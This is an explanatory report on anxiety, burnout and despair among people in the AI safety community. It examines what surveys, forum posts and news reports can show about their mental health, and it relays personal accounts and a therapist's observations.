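# Anxiety, burnout and despair in the AI safety community

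## Who the AI safety community is and what the terms mean

On 30 November 2026, makataomu (2026), a newcomer to AI safety, posted *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* on the web forum LessWrong. The post describes how signs of poor mental health had been mistaken for failures of discipline. The writer had put it off for about six months, partly because advanced AI seemed likely to arrive so soon.

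AI safety is the attempt to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders, students and forum writers who do this work or hope to. Much of their technical work is on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Many members fear a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Members have written for years about how this prospect affects them emotionally. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) lists many such posts and was expanded in April 2023, after a year of large advances in AI.

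### Who belongs to it

On the order of a thousand people worked full time in AI safety in 2025, and many more study to enter the field, write about it or apply to join it.

Some members work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000 people. The count is rough because it includes temporary fellows and people with generic job titles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said it was too low but declined to give a better one. Not everyone in these jobs fears extinction, since the count also includes people who work on security and on chatbots' effects on their users.

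Governments run bodies that test AI, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of their staff are not engineers. Shapira (2026) interviewed Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a humanities graduate, in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* Hastings-Woodhouse took up AI safety in 2023, spent a year as the UK institute's digital communications officer and now writes about AI safety independently.

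The community also includes non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a circle of non-profits that mainly fear existential risk has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety". The circle is close-knit, and its personal ties extend to AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and METR acknowledged in May 2026 that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties plausibly affect mental health as well as independence, because a person who confides in a friend about strain may also be confiding in a future employer or funder.

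Newcomers often enter through fellowships, which are paid placements lasting weeks or months. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that take applicants from outside the usual university and company routes, and most of these programmes require no doctorate. Application windows are short and open once or twice a year, so a person who misses one may wait months for the next. Taking a fellowship can mean a large pay cut. Matthew Khoriaty told a reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for a fellowship at the non-profit Pivotal that paid a third as much.

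Two forums connect these people, including those who live far from San Francisco or London. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, founded the movement. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes it as distinct from the AI "doomers" but overlapping with them. The EA Forum is for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Most first-person accounts of anxiety, burnout and despair in the field appear on one of these forums.

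### What members expect, and who disagrees

Members often express their fear as a probability of doom, written p(doom), which is the chance they give to an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some people count only extinction as doom, while others include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. A figure also needs a date, since a 10% chance within ten years is a much graver claim than a 10% chance by 2100.

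Timelines are a person's estimate of how soon AI will match or exceed human ability. These estimates can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys of AI researchers. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. People in the safety community tend to expect it sooner. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of job roles, and a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* disagreed about whether memos circulated at the event had swayed the answers. One defender of the survey conceded that some attendees had probably been open to such influence, but thought many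 had likely answered before reading the memos.

Timelines can affect small decisions. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, told Marketplace that he now steps onto crossings while cars are still approaching, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. Taken literally, and assuming a hit would kill him, that trade makes sense only if he expects to live less than another billion seconds, or about 32 years.

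Public statements grew darker in the autumn of 2026. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. By November, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, and wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones, which collected both statements, treated the six-month fear as an outlier and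 reported that most of the community still thinks such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

The evidence for the shortest timelines is in dispute. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already progressing very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. OpenAI then published richer data on its own work and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the rate of progress.

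The mathematician Timothy Gowers is unsure how worried to be about extinction risk from AI, and for that reason he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians in AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that climate change had until recently been his "anxiety of choice". The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, announced his move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved exceeds eight million. This calculation supports a move like Tsimerman's, and it also helps explain why a person might feel unable to rest.

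The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise p(doom) estimates in a 2024 essay, which they reposted in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can partly deduce the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has comparable past events or a theory of that quality for extinction by AI. They think a p(doom) makes vague intuition look like measurement. They do not accuse forecasters of bad faith, and they approve of numerical forecasts in general. *The AI Risk Spectrum* grants that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom but defends subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a government may do with an informed guess,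 and it doesn't settle how a person who sincerely holds a high estimate will feel.

Other optimists told the Los Angeles Times that past predictions of doom mostly failed because people noticed problems and fixed them, and that even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world.

### Anxiety, burnout and despair

Anxiety is persistent fear or worry about a future harm, and healthy people can have a good deal of it. A clinician diagnoses an anxiety disorder when the anxiety meets set criteria. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires excessive worry about a number of events or activities, on more days than not for at least six months. The person must also find the worry hard to control, have at least three further symptoms, such as restlessness, muscle tension or poor sleep, and suffer marked distress or difficulty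 in daily life. Worry about a single subject, however intense, does not meet these criteria. To judge whether worry about AI is excessive, a clinician needs some view of how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree about that.

Burnout has a narrower meaning than everyday speech gives it. The World Health Organization, in the eleventh revision of its *International Classification of Diseases*, describes it as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress that nobody has managed successfully. It has three parts:

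- a feeling of exhaustion or depleted energy
- growing mental distance from one's job, or negativity or cynicism about it
- a sense of ineffectiveness and lack of accomplishment

The World Health Organization classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the word only to work. A model tester who is exhausted but still finds the job worthwhile has one of burnout's three parts. A student who lies awake worrying about extinction but has no job in the field may be in serious trouble, but does not have burnout in this sense.

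Despair is the feeling that nothing one does can help. It is different from believing that success is unlikely. Two researchers can both put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 5%, and one goes to work with interest while the other sees no reason to get up. Scammell and DivineMango rely on this distinction when they describe their ideal as wellbeing that would last even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero. Despair is not a diagnosis, though clinicians count hopelessness about the future among the symptoms of depression.

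Forum writers do not distinguish between the three terms. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* claims that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork, which makes what this report calls despair the usual cause of burnout. *Knowing too much alone* borrows the idea of "pre-traumatic stress", distress about a disaster that has not yet happened, from research on climate anxiety and contrasts it with ordinary workplace burnout. So when a community member writes "I burned out", readers cannot tell from that sentence alone which condition the writer had.

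People also confuse symptoms, screening scores and diagnoses. A symptom is a single experience, such as a week of bad sleep. A screening score adds up a person's answers about several symptoms. The GAD-7, a common anxiety questionnaire, has seven items about the past two weeks, each worth 0 to 3 points. Researchers often take a total of 10 or more as a sign that the person needs a proper assessment. A diagnosis comes only from that assessment, in which a clinician asks how long the symptoms have lasted, what else might cause them and how much they disrupt the person's life.

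Many people who score high on a questionnaire may not have the disorder it screens for. When Robert Spitzer and colleagues introduced the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, in 2006, a score of 10 or more identified 89% of people with generalised anxiety disorder, and 82% of those without it scored lower. Suppose 1,000 people answer and 50 have the disorder. About 45 of those 50 will score 10 or more, but so will about 171 of the other 950, so only about one high scorer in five has the disorder. If 200 of the 1,000 had it, the share would rise to a little over half. Burnout has no corresponding diagnosis. The Maslach Burnout Inventory, the best-known questionnaire, gives separate scores for exhaustion, detachment and accomplishment, and researchers choose where to draw any line between "burned out" and "not burned out".

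### What posts, surveys and news reports can establish

A first-person post is good evidence that something happened to one person, and often the only evidence of how it felt. It is much weaker evidence of causes. Makataomu reports a tendency towards depressive feelings going back many years, so the post cannot show how they would have fared in another career. It also cannot show how common the experience is, because people choose whether to publish. That choice may make the experience look rarer or more common than it is. *Knowing too much alone* suggests that people who work on these questions already expect ridicule before they start explaining how the work affects them. The expectation has some basis, since most people find AI only modestly useful, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*.

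Therapists can notice patterns across clients that no single client would see, but their accounts have a related limit because they meet only people who seek help. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, also alters every example to protect the clients, so outsiders cannot check them.

A survey, unlike a post, can measure how many people report a problem, but the result describes only those who answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much this can matter. People who chose to attend a talk on AI risk at Harvard gave a median chance of about 50% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Self-selection, the distortion that arises when people decide whether to take part, probably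 explains much of the gap, though the wording, answer format and date also differed. In mental health surveys, the direction of the error is hard to guess because people in distress may welcome a questionnaire on the subject or be too tired to open it, and people who have already quit may never receive it.

Reporters can reach people who would never post online, and they can check employers and dates and ask an organisation to respond to a complaint. But their reporting still depends on who talks to them and whom they quote. Everyone the Marketplace reporter spoke to at a San Francisco picnic expressed urgency, but the organiser had advertised the picnic as a place to discuss slowing AI down. Mother Jones acknowledged drawing its quotations from some of the most alarmed people in the field.

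Details also change in retelling. Hubinger wrote of a risk "within the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to about 2036. The Los Angeles Times reported this correctly in the body of its article, but the summary at the top said AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's sentence accurately to criticise it, but a few lines later restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". Anyone who read only one of these restatements would think Hubinger's forecast period ended several years earlier than it does.

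## What the surveys measured

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to tackle large global problems, released a podcast episode about the psychological strain of that work. The guest, Spencer Greenberg, founded Clearer Thinking, a website of psychological tools and research. His team had recently surveyed people who work on existential risk and similar causes, and community members soon cited the results as evidence about AI safety. The results are the most detailed recent figures on strain in the field, but they describe a small, self-selected group of people from several causes.

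### The 2026 survey

Clearer Thinking posted a link to an anonymous survey on the EA Forum and invited anyone who worked, or had worked, on a high-impact problem to take it. The invitation listed AI safety alongside climate change, animal welfare, global health, biological and nuclear safety, and existential risk in general. The survey took about five minutes without the optional sections and ten to fifteen with them. Because some people skipped sections or stopped partway, each question received between about 60 and 110 answers. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (80,000 Hours, 2026) gives the number of respondents as approximately 80. They were typically about 25 to 45 years old and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

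Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI safety, so his results combine alignment researchers with, for example, animal welfare campaigners who cannot stop thinking about factory farms. The answers also predate mid-June 2026, when he recorded the episode with the host, Luisa Rodriguez, so they don't measure the mood after the public warnings of that autumn.

Respondents picked from a list of psychological challenges. The table gives the nine results that Greenberg or 80,000 Hours published. The right-hand column shows how far each figure could plausibly be off by chance alone, assuming 80 people answered.

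| Challenge | Share who reported it | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 58–78% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% | 49–71% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% |
| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% |
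| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% | 18–38% |
| Fear of death | 22% | 13–31% |

The median respondent picked six challenges. The nine published percentages add up to 408%, or an average of about four challenges per person, so the list probably included other challenges that neither account mentions.

Difficulty switching off is the item with the clearest meaning. One respondent explained that, with unlimited need in the world, "no amount of work registers as enough". Burnout is harder to interpret. Greenberg said on the podcast that the word can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. A respondent could therefore tick it for one bad month that falls well short of the World Health Organization's description. The 59% is the share of respondents who had some experience of what they themselves call burnout.

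The team combined hopelessness with depression because depressed people very often feel hopeless. This is a reasonable way to keep a questionnaire short, but it leaves despair about AI unmeasured. Someone with a long history of depression who is fairly optimistic about AI policy would tick the item, and so would a healthy person who has concluded that nobody can prevent a catastrophe.

The share of respondents who reported a fear of death depended on how the question was asked. When the team offered it on a list, 22% selected it, but only about 9% mentioned it in answer to an open question about the challenges they faced. Neither figure is the true one, because people pick worries from a list that they would not have raised themselves and forget worries they do have when answering an open question. The other percentages in the table would probably also have been lower if respondents had been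 left to name their own problems.

The survey also had no way to record a benefit. One question asked how difficult the work had been for the respondent's mental health, with zero as the lowest answer. According to Rodriguez, a couple of respondents complained that they could not report that the work had helped. They said hopelessness had been a serious problem for them, and working on the causes had relieved it.

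Of the respondents, 52% said these problems had at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures whether anyone's judgement had suffered. "Considered" could mean anything from a passing thought to drafting a resignation letter.

Yet Greenberg reported that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Rodriguez found this surprising, given how many had thought of leaving. Greenberg replied that these two diagnoses describe particular patterns and do not capture everything that people find psychologically hard. Timing might also explain some of the difference, because screening questionnaires typically look back only two weeks, while a person can have considered leaving at any point in a career. Someone who nearly quit in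 2024 and has since recovered would count towards the 45% and show no sign of a disorder in 2026. Greenberg gave neither a count nor a cut-off score, so it is difficult to compare "very few" with the rate in the general population.

Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name these among the most helpful things they had done. The survey did not compare these respondents with similar people who had not tried them, so it cannot show whether they helped.

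### How chance and self-selection could change the figures

Suppose 80 people answered the question on burnout. Then 59% is 47 people. If they had been a random sample of everyone in the field, statisticians would measure the likely error with the standard error of a proportion:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.59 × 0.41 / 80) ≈ 0.055

In about 95% of random samples, the result falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Here that is about 11 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 48 to 70%. The range would be about 50 to 68% with 110 answers and about 47 to 71% with 60.

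These ranges are too wide to rank the five most common problems reliably. Imposter syndrome was six points ahead of anxiety, a difference of about five people. The claim that "more than half" of people in the field are less effective is also uncertain, because it is based on a figure of 52% with a range of about 41 to 63%. The gap between the top five problems and the bottom four is probably too large to be due to chance.

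All of this assumes a random sample, but Clearer Thinking surveyed volunteers. It invited them to a survey about "psychological challenges", which is likely to attract people who have had some. The resulting error could be much larger than the error from chance, as the following example shows. All of its inputs are invented except the 59% and the 80.

Suppose that 500 people received the invitation and 80 answered, of whom 47 (about 59%) were burnt out. If 20% of the 420 who did not answer were burnt out, that would add 84 people, for a total of 131 out of 500, or about 26%. The survey would have reported more than twice the true rate, which would lie far below the range of 48 to 70%.

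The estimated burnout rate depends almost entirely on the invented 20% figure for people who did not answer, because they make up 84% of the group. The true rate would be about 18% if 10% of them were burnt out, and about 72% if 75% were. Nobody has data on the people who saw the link and ignored it, or knows how many there were.

More answers would not solve this. If 5,000 people had received the invitation and 800 had answered in the same proportions, the range due to chance would have narrowed to about 56 to 62%, but the true rate would still have been 26%. A better design would start from a fixed list of people, such as the staff of ten organisations, record how many replied, and then press a few of the others, chosen at random, to answer one or two questions.

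People who quit partway may have caused a similar error within the survey. If those with little to report quit first, the 60 people who answered some questions would be a more troubled group than the 110 who answered others. Neither Greenberg nor 80,000 Hours said how many people answered each question, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

### The 2024 survey in Australia and New Zealand

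One earlier survey, *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected*, did focus on AI safety, and its title gives the main result. The organiser first held 35 interviews to learn what was holding people back, then used a questionnaire to measure how common or severe each obstacle was. Of the 37 respondents, only 17 had a job in AI safety, and the other 20 hoped to get one. Twenty-one were in or aiming for technical work, 13 governance and policy, and 3 movement building.

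The questions about mental health, which covered loneliness and self-doubt, offered five answers: never, rarely, sometimes, often and always. The headline includes people who answered "sometimes", so it combines people who are often lonely with people who occasionally are, and most adults would probably admit to the second. It is a much weaker claim than the finding in Greenberg's survey that 32% picked loneliness or isolation as a challenge of their work. Both results could easily be true of the same group.

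Two-thirds of 37 is about 25 people, and chance alone gives a range of about 50 to 80%. The sample also combines 17 people who work in the field with 20 who are trying to get in, and loneliness could be mainly a problem for either group. If all 20 hopefuls were among the 25, only 5 of the 17 jobholders felt lonely, or 29%. If all 17 jobholders were among them, only 8 of the 20 hopefuls felt lonely, or 40%.

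The highest-rated obstacles were practical. Respondents rated the lack of local, well-paid AI safety jobs at 3.11 on average and the lack of mentorship at 3.03, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), where 3 meant "moderately". The organiser measured loneliness on a different scale, by frequency rather than intensity, so the scores do not show which mattered more. But a shortage of local jobs and mentors could make people lonely, particularly in two countries far from San Francisco and London. The survey is better evidence about people at the edge of the field, including those with no job in it yet, than about staff at the main organisations.

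### Surveys of effective altruists

No published survey has asked a systematic sample of the AI safety community about its mental health. *Knowing too much alone* says it relies on analogy because its author knew of no study on the subject. Researchers have, however, surveyed effective altruists several times, and that group overlaps with the AI safety community.

The largest of these surveys had more positive results than Greenberg's. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, asked respondents whether their experiences with effective altruism had increased or decreased their mental health. More than twice as many reported an increase (36.8%) as a decrease (13.6% some decrease, 2.8% a great decrease), while 36.0% reported no real change.

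This contradicts the 2026 results less than it seems to. A person may find friends and a sense of purpose in the movement, feel better for it overall, and still be unable to relax at night. Sleegers and Moss asked about the net effect and allowed answers in both directions, while Greenberg's team asked about problems, and these choices strongly influenced the kind of result each survey could produce.

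Highly engaged respondents to the 2022 survey were more likely than others to report an improvement, and also more likely to report a decline. Less engaged respondents mostly reported no change. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism later asked Moss to look for differences between groups. He found no significant difference by level of engagement, the team reports in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*. These findings fit together if the gains and losses among highly engaged people roughly cancel out in the average, which would then hide that deep involvement seems to suit some people very well and others very badly.

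Moss also found no significant difference between people who prioritised the long-term future, a category that includes AI risk, and those who prioritised present-day causes such as global poverty. This is the closest these surveys come to testing whether worrying about AI is worse for people than worrying about something else. It is a weak test because people can prioritise AI risk without working on it, and because the fieldwork took place in late 2022, before the large advances in AI of the following years. The community health team notes that the situation may have changed as concern about existential risk grew.

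Self-selection probably biased the 2022 survey in the opposite direction from Greenberg's. People who left the movement because it had made them miserable were unlikely to answer a survey of its members. Clearer Thinking invited people who had stopped doing this kind of work, although they still had to come across the link. There is also no good baseline. According to the community health team, nobody has compared effective altruists with people of similar age, gender, country and education outside the movement, although surveys of early-career academics report many of the same problems.

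Three other surveys focused on mental health, and none of them aimed to be representative. The first drew 303 answers, and *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* warns readers not to take its point estimates at face value because the data are noisy. The second asked about people's experiences and what had helped them. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* says the organisers deliberately did not measure again how common mental health problems were.

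About 187 people took the third survey. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, by Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas, reported that 55% struggled with concentration, attention and focus, 36% with productivity and 34% with procrastination. More than a quarter had been diagnosed with, or suspected they had, depression, an anxiety disorder or ADHD. Average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, against 7.3 for the European Union in 2018. Even so, 58% rated their mental health as good or better.

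Jennings and colleagues say their survey cannot show how common anything is in the community, because people who were struggling were more likely to take part and because they had advertised it heavily in circles interested in mental health and productivity. A commenter noticed that women and highly engaged members were heavily over-represented compared with the general EA Survey. The same warning applies to Greenberg's results, so his percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole field.

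Some surveys seem to have no published results. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, closed a new community survey on 15 March 2026 and promised results in April or May, but none seem to have appeared. One reader had suggested cutting the questionnaire from fifteen minutes to five, which might have attracted significantly more answers. A shorter form would also have reduced self-selection, because it takes less effort from people with little interest in the subject. In 2025 another questionnaire invited people in AI development, policy and safety to describe the emotional effects of long-term engagement with AI. Its organiser promised participants a report, but there seems to be no public version. Fellowship organisers also follow up with their alumni, but the figures they publish are mostly about jobs and further placements.

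### Estimates of lost output

Later in 2026 a contributor to the EA Forum asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 for a rough estimate of how much output the AI safety field loses to poor mental health. The estimate was about 6 to 7%, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3 and 13%. The contributor had only skimmed the model's reasoning but found the conclusion fairly plausible, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

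This figure is a guess. AI safety has no common unit of output for adding up an evaluation, a policy briefing and a good conversation with a minister, so nobody can measure what percentage of the total is lost. The available evidence is survey data such as Greenberg's 52%, and anyone using it to estimate the loss has to decide how much work a person loses when they say that their problems hurt their effectiveness "at least moderately".

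That decision can account for the whole estimate. Suppose the 52% figure holds for the entire field and everyone else loses nothing. If "at least moderately" means losing an eighth of one's output, the field loses 6.5%. If it means 5%, the field loses 2.6%, and if it means 25%, the field loses 13%. These conversion rates are invented, and the model may have produced its estimate another way. But they reproduce its central figure and nearly all of its range from one assumption that no survey has checked. Self-selection also changes the result. If only 20% of the people who did not answer were affected, and the earlier invented response rate of 80 in 500 held, the overall share would fall from 52% to about 25%, and the central estimate from 6.5% to about 3%.

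The model's 80% range also can't be checked the way the 48 to 70% range for burnout can. The burnout range follows from a formula and a known number of answers, while the model's range reflects uncertainty about its assumptions. It would deserve some trust if about four in five of the model's similar ranges had contained the true value, but the true loss is never observed, so there is no way to build that record.

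The baseline for measuring lost productivity is also unclear. The belief that the stakes are enormous probably makes people anxious, but it also brings them into the field and leads them to work longer hours. A researcher who works 55 anxious hours a week may get less done per hour than a calm colleague who works 40, but more in total. An estimate that counts the work lost to anxiety but not the extra hours that come from the same belief will overstate the loss.

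Other figures on lost work have similar problems. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated that they had worked nearly 15 hours a week less than they had planned, and many blamed mental wellbeing or other internal causes for most of the shortfall. This is a poor measure of lost output, since an over-ambitious plan produces the same shortfall. Rethink Wellbeing has said that 74% of effective altruists affected by poor mental health have unmet needs, which could reduce their productivity by up to 35%. The 74% may come from the 2023 survey, in which 26% said they were getting the support they needed. If so, it describes people who volunteered for a mental health survey, and most of the 74% said their needs were partly met.

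Rethink Wellbeing also reports that participants in its programme, which is based on cognitive behavioural therapy, gained the equivalent of about eight extra working hours a week. Participants estimated this gain themselves, and the organisation has an interest in the result. People tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved somewhat over the following twelve weeks without any programme. Rethink Wellbeing could estimate how much by randomly assigning half of its applicants to start later and comparing the two groups before the later group begins.

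## Anxiety about catastrophe as a daily state

In Greenberg's survey, 54% of respondents reported anxiety or worry. Personal accounts give a better idea of what that worry is like from day to day. Parv Mahajan, a student who works on AI safety, published *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (Mahajan, 2025) shortly before his twentieth birthday. He wrote that for many months he would look at a leaf, a building or a light and cry, because he did not want a world with these things in it to end.

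### What people describe

Mahajan's fear grew as he watched AI improve. Over one semester Claude, Anthropic's AI model, went from not understanding his homework to solving it easily. He also followed METR's chart of time horizons, which shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. When the chart reached four hours, he felt both thrilled and appalled, which he calls "hype-dread". He stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time. On some days he worked until he couldn't string a sentence together, and on others he did nothing. He felt very lonely.

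By the time he published the post, he was crying less but still mourning, and people told him he looked happier than he had in months. He later told readers that the post sounded more depressed than he intended and that he was happy most days.

Several people replied that they had been through the same thing. One 24-year-old had read Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* at 21. The essay is a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. They then spent nearly a year burned out, weeping at night and imagining digital superintelligences tearing away everyone they loved. They now do AI safety research, find it rewarding and feel much calmer, though flashes of the terror return. They call that year burnout, but they mention no job at the time, and their description is closer to anxiety and grief. It lasted long enough for generalised anxiety disorder, but worry about a single subject would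 not meet the criteria.

Another reader, aged 21, had recovered over about a year. After depression and a breakup showed them that their state of mind was hurting the people they loved, they turned to meditation, coaching and a lot of self-experimentation. A third had spent three years believing that the world would end, which they now compare to a nightmare. Therapy, a loving partner and staying busy with learning had helped. In an older EA Forum thread, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone describes seeking counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months. They likened it to a terminal diagnosis. This person found that antidepressants helped, and kept saving for retirement while spending more freely and throwing more parties.

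The fear also affects ordinary plans. In *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), Jurkovic thinks he will probably never buy a second pair of winter boots, because he lives somewhere fairly warm and doubts that the world as we know it will last more than a decade. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes a person who struggles to make normal decisions because they can no longer picture raising a child through its different stages. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a parent doesn't know whether their baby daughter will have an adolescence.

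At least two of the people recovered without deciding that the danger had shrunk. The 24-year-old says they do not dismiss the risk, and the 21-year-old still thinks doom is possible and perhaps likely. AI advanced greatly while the 24-year-old was calming down. The strength of a person's fear must therefore depend on more than their estimate of the danger.

Temperament and circumstance explain some of the rest. The 24-year-old reports a naturally low threshold for fear, and the 21-year-old's worst period included a breakup. Age may matter too. A reader in their mid-thirties partly agreed with Mahajan but also thought that being twenty had simply felt like this. Another reader, also about to turn 20, felt mostly thrill, though they thought total extinction very unlikely. The thread probably makes recovery look more common than it is, because people who have recovered are more likely to post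 encouragement. One 21-year-old student who had not recovered described an existential, depressive cycle and wondered how much longer distraction would work.

### From excitement to constant alarm

Before interviewing Greenberg, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said they described the anxiety as developing in roughly three stages.

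The anxiety often starts with a high. Rodriguez had one when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She felt that she had learned something important and true that few people were acting on, and that she could help. She also found the ideas interesting, like good science fiction. Greenberg thinks this kind of high is common, and not only in AI safety, because people are drawn to special knowledge that seems to bear on the fate of the world. Such knowledge can give them a purpose and a community that shares it.

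Rodriguez described a chronic, low-grade emergency state. Regular reminders that humanity is in danger keep a person's threat system, the reactions that prepare the body and mind for danger, switched on. Greenberg described the resulting hypervigilance as preparation for drastic action. This is useful when a car swerves towards someone, since they jump out of the way and then calm down. When the danger may be years away, there is no such action to take, so the preparation continues. Greenberg said that it can disturb digestion, among other things, and that he has had a worrier's mind for most of his life.

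In the last stage, people compulsively check news sites and X and feel unable to slow down. Rodriguez guessed that people want to watch a danger approach because watching feels safer than being surprised. Greenberg added that many people open social media to rest or to avoid something else, and end up more alert.

This account comes from a couple of clinicians and the clients they happened to see. Nobody has followed a group of newcomers to find out how many pass through all three stages. The order can vary. Mahajan felt excitement and dread together each time METR published a new number, and a 15-year-old who replied to him described isolation and bewilderment with no early high.

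### Why checking keeps the fear alive

Reading alarming AI news every day often doesn't make it less frightening, even though people usually become less afraid of something when they face it repeatedly and nothing bad happens. Greenberg explained why with the example of a friend who is extremely afraid of flying but flies regularly. The friend checks the weather constantly, flies if the forecast is perfect, and cancels or travels some other way if it is doubtful.

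A man who is afraid of flying watches the weather closely and travels only when it is perfect. All of his flights end safely, but he concludes that flying is safe only for people who take these precautions. Each safe landing seems to confirm that he was right to check, so he stays afraid. To lose the fear, he would have to fly in mediocre weather without looking at the forecast and land safely.

A person who refreshes X for news of AI can learn a similar rule, which is that things are bearable as long as they have seen the latest. They never find out that an evening without the news would also have been bearable. An excerpt from *An appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me* shows how far this can go. Its writer was spending "every free second" searching the internet for AGI timelines. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as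 people can.)

Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is safe while existential risk is a real danger, and answered that following every update does not make anyone safer. If anything, her friend has more reason to check the forecast than most people have to check AI news. The friend can cancel a flight, but most people who read at midnight that a new model has come out have no similar action to take.

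Greenberg also estimated that at least 97% of the time, a person who checks an article finds no new danger and is only reminded of one they already knew about. The number is a guess made in conversation. At that rate, someone who checks 20 times a day would find about four new dangers a week and have about 136 reminders. The share of real news may have risen with the public warnings of autumn 2026, although reading about the same resignation in ten places still provides only one piece of news.

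Greenberg accepts that people in the field need to follow some of this news to do their jobs. The test is whether the reading could change anything the person does.

### Six patterns from one therapist's practice

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who disguises his clients' details, published a list in 2023 of six problems he repeatedly saw in people who work on AI safety. The table gives his client example for each problem.

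| Pattern | Ivanov's illustration |
|---|---|
| AGI will bring either doom or utopia, so everything else seems meaningless | An engineer at a company that fights ageing quits his job and wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth |
| Nobody knows when AGI will come or whether it will be safe, so the person feels they have no control | An anxious woman sees a therapist who treats her fear as irrational, and she becomes more anxious |
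| Other people don't care much about AI safety, so the person feels alienated | A researcher who lives far from the main hubs raises alignment at his aunt's birthday party and finds his family only a little curious |
| The work seems so important that the person neglects the rest of life and burns out | An undergraduate thinks about nothing else, then becomes depressed when he can no longer work |
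| Everyone in the field seems extremely clever, so the person doubts that they can contribute | A graduate is too intimidated to apply for a long time, then collects rejections and takes a job elsewhere |
| Many eminent scientists are unworried, so the person wonders whether they are overreacting | A computer scientist finds the arguments for extinction risk solid but wavers under social pressure |

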